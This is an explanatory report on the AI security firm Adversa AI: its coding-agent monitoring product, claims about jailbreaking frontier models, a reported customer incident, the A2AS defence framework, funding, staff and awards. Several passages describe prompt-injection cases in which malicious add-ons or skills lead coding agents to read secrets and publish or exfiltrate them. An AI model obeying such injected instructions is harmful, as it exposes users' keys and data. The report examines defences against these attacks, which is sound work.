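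In the company's own example, an agent installs a malicious add-on, follows its instructions, reads a secret key and publishes code that contains the key. The program collects the evidence from the agent's exchanges with the model and its tools, from the developer's machine and from the agent vendor's records. It also treats an agent as less trustworthy when the agent has just read outside material. After opening a web page, for example, the agent may lose the right to read secrets or contact the internet. This rule has an advantage over a filter that looks for suspicious phrases because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording.

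A strict version of the rule would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because coding agents read outside pages all day. The company therefore has the program start by only watching, so that customers can see what it would have blocked before they let it block anything. The program also "fails open", which means that if it crashes, developers can keep working, but without its protection.

The product covers less than the company's older promise to protect AI systems in general. Adversa AI's *AI detection and response for agents* says the product covers coding agents that the customer has approved, but not customer-made AI applications or business agents that run in other companies' online services. The company advertises more than 100 ready-made rules on that page and more than 300 on its main product page, so one of the pages may be out of date.

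Other companies sell similar protection. SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026) describes a product from the security firm Snyk that controls agents' tools and actions as they work. SecurityWeek's *New Edamame Platform Aims to Catch AI Coding Agents* covers a French start-up that watches for agents drifting from their task.

### The four-hour claim and the first customer

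The company's claim that it can break any frontier model in under four hours has some indirect support. Polyakov's 2023 attack on GPT-4 took about two hours, but that was only one model, and breaking it meant getting it to write forbidden text. In the 2025 comparison, one jailbreak worked on only four of the seven models, although other attacks may have worked on the remaining three.

The claim is plausible if one forbidden answer counts as a break, but neither result shows that the team could take control of a well-defended agent in that time. An outsider checking the claim would also need to know how long every attempt took, including the failures, and the company doesn't publish those times with the claim.

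Adversa AI says that the program was first deployed at a large financial institution, which used it with Codex, Claude Code and Copilot. In the first week, an agent took in a malicious skill, read internal secrets and tried to send them out, but the program stopped it. According to the company, three of the customer's other security systems had missed the attack.

The sequence is believable, since SC Media reports that Snyk has also identified working attacks on coding agents, though Snyk, like Adversa AI, has a product to sell. But all the public evidence for this incident comes from Adversa AI, which has released no technical report for outsiders to check. The comparison with the other systems is also hard to judge. If the program blocked the attack before the secrets left, there was no theft for those systems to detect, and the company itself describes one of them, a log-monitoring system,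 as a tool that finds things afterwards.

The company publishes two measurements from a production deployment in October 2026. The program took a median of 0.2 milliseconds to decide whether to block an action, which suggests that developers wouldn't notice a delay. It also recorded about 2,000 raw signals for each confirmed incident. Neither figure measures how many attacks the program missed or how often it blocked harmless work. The company offers to measure how often the program blocks harmless work during each new customer's trial, but it hasn't published that figure for its first customer.

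## Who has run and funded the company, and how large is it?

Adversa AI changed its leadership at about the same time as its product. Polyakov was chief executive from the company's 2021 debut until at least mid-2025 and was chief technology officer by February 2026. Daniel Rubinstein is now chief executive. Neelou, who presented the company to the public with Polyakov, was working at another security firm by September 2025.

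### From Neelou to Rubinstein

Neelou and Polyakov (2021) described themselves to the US government in September 2021 as founders of "a world-class Israeli startup", in *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176*. Neelou was still chief technology officer when Analytics Insight named him one of ten influential technology chiefs to watch in 2023.

He probably left between then and 29 September 2025, when Wallarm (2025), a firm that protects online services and AI applications, announced a research project he was leading. Wallarm's announcement listed his affiliations as Wallarm and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and didn't mention Adversa. Neither that announcement nor Adversa's announcements from the period give a reason for his departure.

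Polyakov stepped down as chief executive between June 2025 and February 2026. Adversa AI (2025) called him "CEO and founder" on 1 May 2025, and Startupim still listed him as chief executive a month later. On 1 December, Adversa AI (2025) called him only "Co-Founder". By 15 February 2026, when Adversa AI released its free protection tool for OpenClaw, he was "CTO and co-founder".

Rubinstein's name appears in the company's news by 31 March 2026, when Adversa AI (2026) published a photograph of him collecting an award but did not give his title. In October, Startupim listed him as co-founder and chief executive. Adversa AI's *About Us* describes him as a serial entrepreneur who built four start-ups in ten years, but does not name them. He is responsible for sales strategy, partnerships and product direction.

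The founders' 2021 filing names only Neelou and Polyakov. Rubinstein's title of co-founder doesn't show that he was there that year, because start-ups sometimes give the title to someone who joins years later. Adversa AI also uses these titles loosely. In April 2026 it called Polyakov "Founder and CTO", two months after calling him a co-founder.

### Neelou's work on A2AS

Neelou's project, A2AS, and Adversa's current product both aim to protect AI agents while they work. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the project as a security layer that developers can add to an agent without retraining the model. Ivan Novikov, the second of the paper's 18 authors, heads Wallarm and, like Polyakov, is reputed to have invented SSRF.

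A2AS has five controls. The first puts tags around each piece of text the model receives, to mark it as a user's command or a tool's output. The second can add a signature calculated from the text or its source, so software can detect tampering. The third adds standing instructions to reject malicious orders, and the fourth adds the owner's rules for that application. The fifth is a certificate, enforced by ordinary code, that lists the tools, files and commands the agent may use.

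The tags would mark the supplier's contract as outside material, and the standing instructions would tell the model to ignore the contract's hidden order to email out the customer list. If the model followed the order anyway, the certificate could still block the email, unless the owner had given the agent permission to send it.

Neelou and colleagues are too generous in comparing A2AS to HTTPS, the encryption that protects web traffic. HTTPS relies on mathematics, which an attacker can't influence with words, but a model can fail to follow A2AS's tags and standing instructions, just as it can fail to follow SecureClaw's written rules. They criticise earlier defences of this kind for depending on the model's reasoning and so not protecting all models equally well, but their paper has no chapter of test results to show that A2AS does better.

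In Help Net Security's *A2AS framework targets prompt injection and agentic AI security risks*, Neelou complained that companies have to choose among products "with no security guarantees". A2AS can't offer a full guarantee either, since the A2AS paper states that the design of language models makes it impossible to eliminate prompt injection completely. People from Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorganChase are among its authors, which shows that specialists at large companies took an interest, but not that their employers use A2AS.

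### The disputed $10 million

The $10 million figure for Adversa's funding comes from Startupim, whose record is inconsistent. One part lists a seed round in February 2026, with Phoenix Court and 1948 Ventures among the investors. Another lists a seed round led by F7 Ventures in November 2024. The funding history lists only one round, for the full $10 million, in November 2024.

The company may have raised money twice and the directory merged the two rounds, or one of the dates may be wrong. Older versions of the record don't settle which. In June 2025, seven months after the supposed F7 round, Startupim's *Adversa AI Overview* (2025) listed no rounds and no investors. This may not count against the earlier date, because the same record lists funding rounds among its missing information, so the field may simply not have been filled in.

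In May 2026, three months after the supposed second round, Startupim's *Adversa AI · raw details* listed the company's stage as "Seed" and left its total funding blank. It marked the profile as claimed by its owner, so the company may have supplied some of the later figures. GetLatka, another directory, has no record of any funding.

The three funds are real, and an investment in Adversa would be plausible for each:

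- Phoenix Court is a British investment group whose LocalGlobe fund backs companies at the seed stage or earlier.
- 1948 Ventures invests in young companies founded by Israelis, especially those whose technology has both military and civilian uses, according to CTech's *1948 Ventures launches amid war, reaffirms a bright future for Israeli tech*. Startupim's *1948 Ventures · raw details* places it in Miami and dates its founding to 2023.
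- F7 Ventures is a seed fund started by two former Facebook employees, Kelly Graziadei and Joanna Lee Shevelenko, according to F4 Fund's *f7 Ventures Research*.

None of them seems to have publicly announced an investment in Adversa. One sign of a possible connection with 1948 Ventures is that Adversa lists Jim Laverty, a strategic adviser to that fund, under the heading "Angels & Advisors". The company doesn't say which of the eight people listed there are angels, who invest their own money in start-ups, and which only advise.

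If 1948 Ventures did invest, it probably supplied only a small part of the $10 million. When it launched, it expected to invest between $100,000 and $1 million in a typical company, according to Startupim's *1948 Ventures Overview*. The total, the date of the round and the roles of Phoenix Court and F7 Ventures are unconfirmed.

### Staff and location

The company is small but has grown quickly. Startupim counted 4 employees in a record updated on 2 June 2025 and 18 in one updated on 29 October 2026. Startupim doesn't explain how it counts people, and either figure may leave out contractors. The later record lists 11 team members, but eight are the advisers from the company's website. The other three are Polyakov, Rubinstein and Andrey Zaika, the chief operating officer.

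If each employee costs $200,000 a year, 18 people cost $3.6 million a year, and $10 million would pay them for a little under three years. Good sales may reduce how much investor money the company needs, but GetLatka has no revenue figure for it.

A count of four employees makes some of the company's earlier publicity look ambitious. In May 2025 Adversa AI announced that it had already helped Fortune 500 companies and leading suppliers in the United States, Europe and Asia test and protect their most critical AI systems. A handful of people could have done this for a few customers, especially with automated tools, but the announcement names no customers and gives no number. A Startupim profile published the following month describes a team of experts in mathematics, data science, cybersecurity and neuroscience.

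Adversa AI Ltd is registered in Israel as a private company. According to the registry data in Startupim's record, it is active, filed an annual report in August 2025 and has no registered charges (lenders' claims on its property). Its registered address on Rothschild Boulevard is also the only office Startupim lists. In October 2026 Adversa AI (2026) announced its coding-agent product from Tel Aviv.

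Its ties to the United States are looser. In their 2021 comment to the government, Neelou and Polyakov gave their address only as "United States" and called the company Israeli. Several later announcements carry a San Francisco dateline, but they concern awards given during the RSA Conference, a large security trade fair held there, so they aren't evidence of an American office.

The advisers are a stronger connection to the United States, where seven of the eight are based. The other is in Singapore. Michael Coates was head of security at Twitter and Mozilla, the same job that many of Adversa's potential customers hold. Kapil Raina, formerly of the security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler, and Ollie Kwan, formerly of Tenable and Akamai, advise on how to bring products to market. The company has a technical founder and an Israeli office, and has evidently looked abroad for help with selling.

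### Awards and analysts

Adversa AI advertises more than 20 industry awards. An award is stronger evidence if the organisers name the judges, say how many companies competed and explain what the judges examined. It also matters whether companies paid to enter, as they do for many trade awards. In its announcements of the awards below, Adversa AI doesn't say whether it paid.

In June 2022 Cyber Defense Magazine gave the company an award for "Next Gen Adversarial ML Threat Mitigation". Adversa AI called it an honour to be the first winner in the category, but a category so new and narrow may have few entrants. The announcement doesn't name any judges or give the number of competitors. It quotes the magazine's publisher, Gary Miliefsky, who praised the company for understanding future threats, offering a cost-effective solution and innovating.

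In 2025 the company won another of the magazine's awards, this time for securing generative AI, and Miliefsky praised it for the same three things in almost the same words. By then the company was selling a different product against different attacks. The praise seems to be a standard text for winners, and it contains little information about either product. The company won again in 2026, as "Most Innovative Agentic AI Security". Adversa AI said the organisers had chosen it from hundreds of vendors, but didn't say how many had competed for that title.

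A contest held by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, is better evidence. In December 2025 Adversa AI announced that it had won the alliance's Startup Pitchapalooza, from a field it described as "over 40 startups". The judges included security executives from the American government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the United Nations' computing centre, Graham Holdings and the investment firm BlackRock.

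People in such jobs buy security products and know what their organisations need. But they were judging a pitch, and the announcement describes the questions they considered and no trial of the software against attacks. The win is good evidence that the company could explain a relevant product to likely customers, but it doesn't support the company's claim, in the announcement's headline, to be the "Leading Platform" in its field. The judges were considering the older testing platform, because the contest took place almost a year before the coding-agent product launched.

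In April 2026 Adversa AI won an Artificial Intelligence Excellence Award for safety and alignment. The company said "leading AI experts and business executives" made the decision, but did not name them or the organisation behind the award.

On its website, the company also lists itself as an IDC Innovator, a Gartner Representative Vendor, a KuppingerCole Innovation Leader and an entry in Wavestone's Radar. All four are analyst firms, which study markets and advise buyers. Gartner uses "representative vendor" for companies that it names as examples of a market, so the label is not a rank. "Innovation Leader" suggests a comparison with competitors. Adversa AI gives no dates or report titles, so a customer can't tell who the competitors were or whether the analysts looked at the current product. The company also doesn't say whether it paid any of the four firms.

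The company says that it has passed SOC 2 audits and holds ISO 27001 certification. Both concern how an organisation protects its own systems and its customers' data, not how many attacks its software stops. A bank would want to see them before installing software that watches its developers.

Polyakov's work on industry standards suggests that other specialists take him seriously. According to his biography, he co-leads the group on agent security at the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry alliance, and belongs to the core team of an OWASP project that scores the severity of AI vulnerabilities. In two announcements in spring 2026, the company said that it "leads" the CoSAI group, rather than co-leads it. The company also advertises that its tests follow frameworks its team helps to write, so it knows the standards early and has a commercial interest in what they require.
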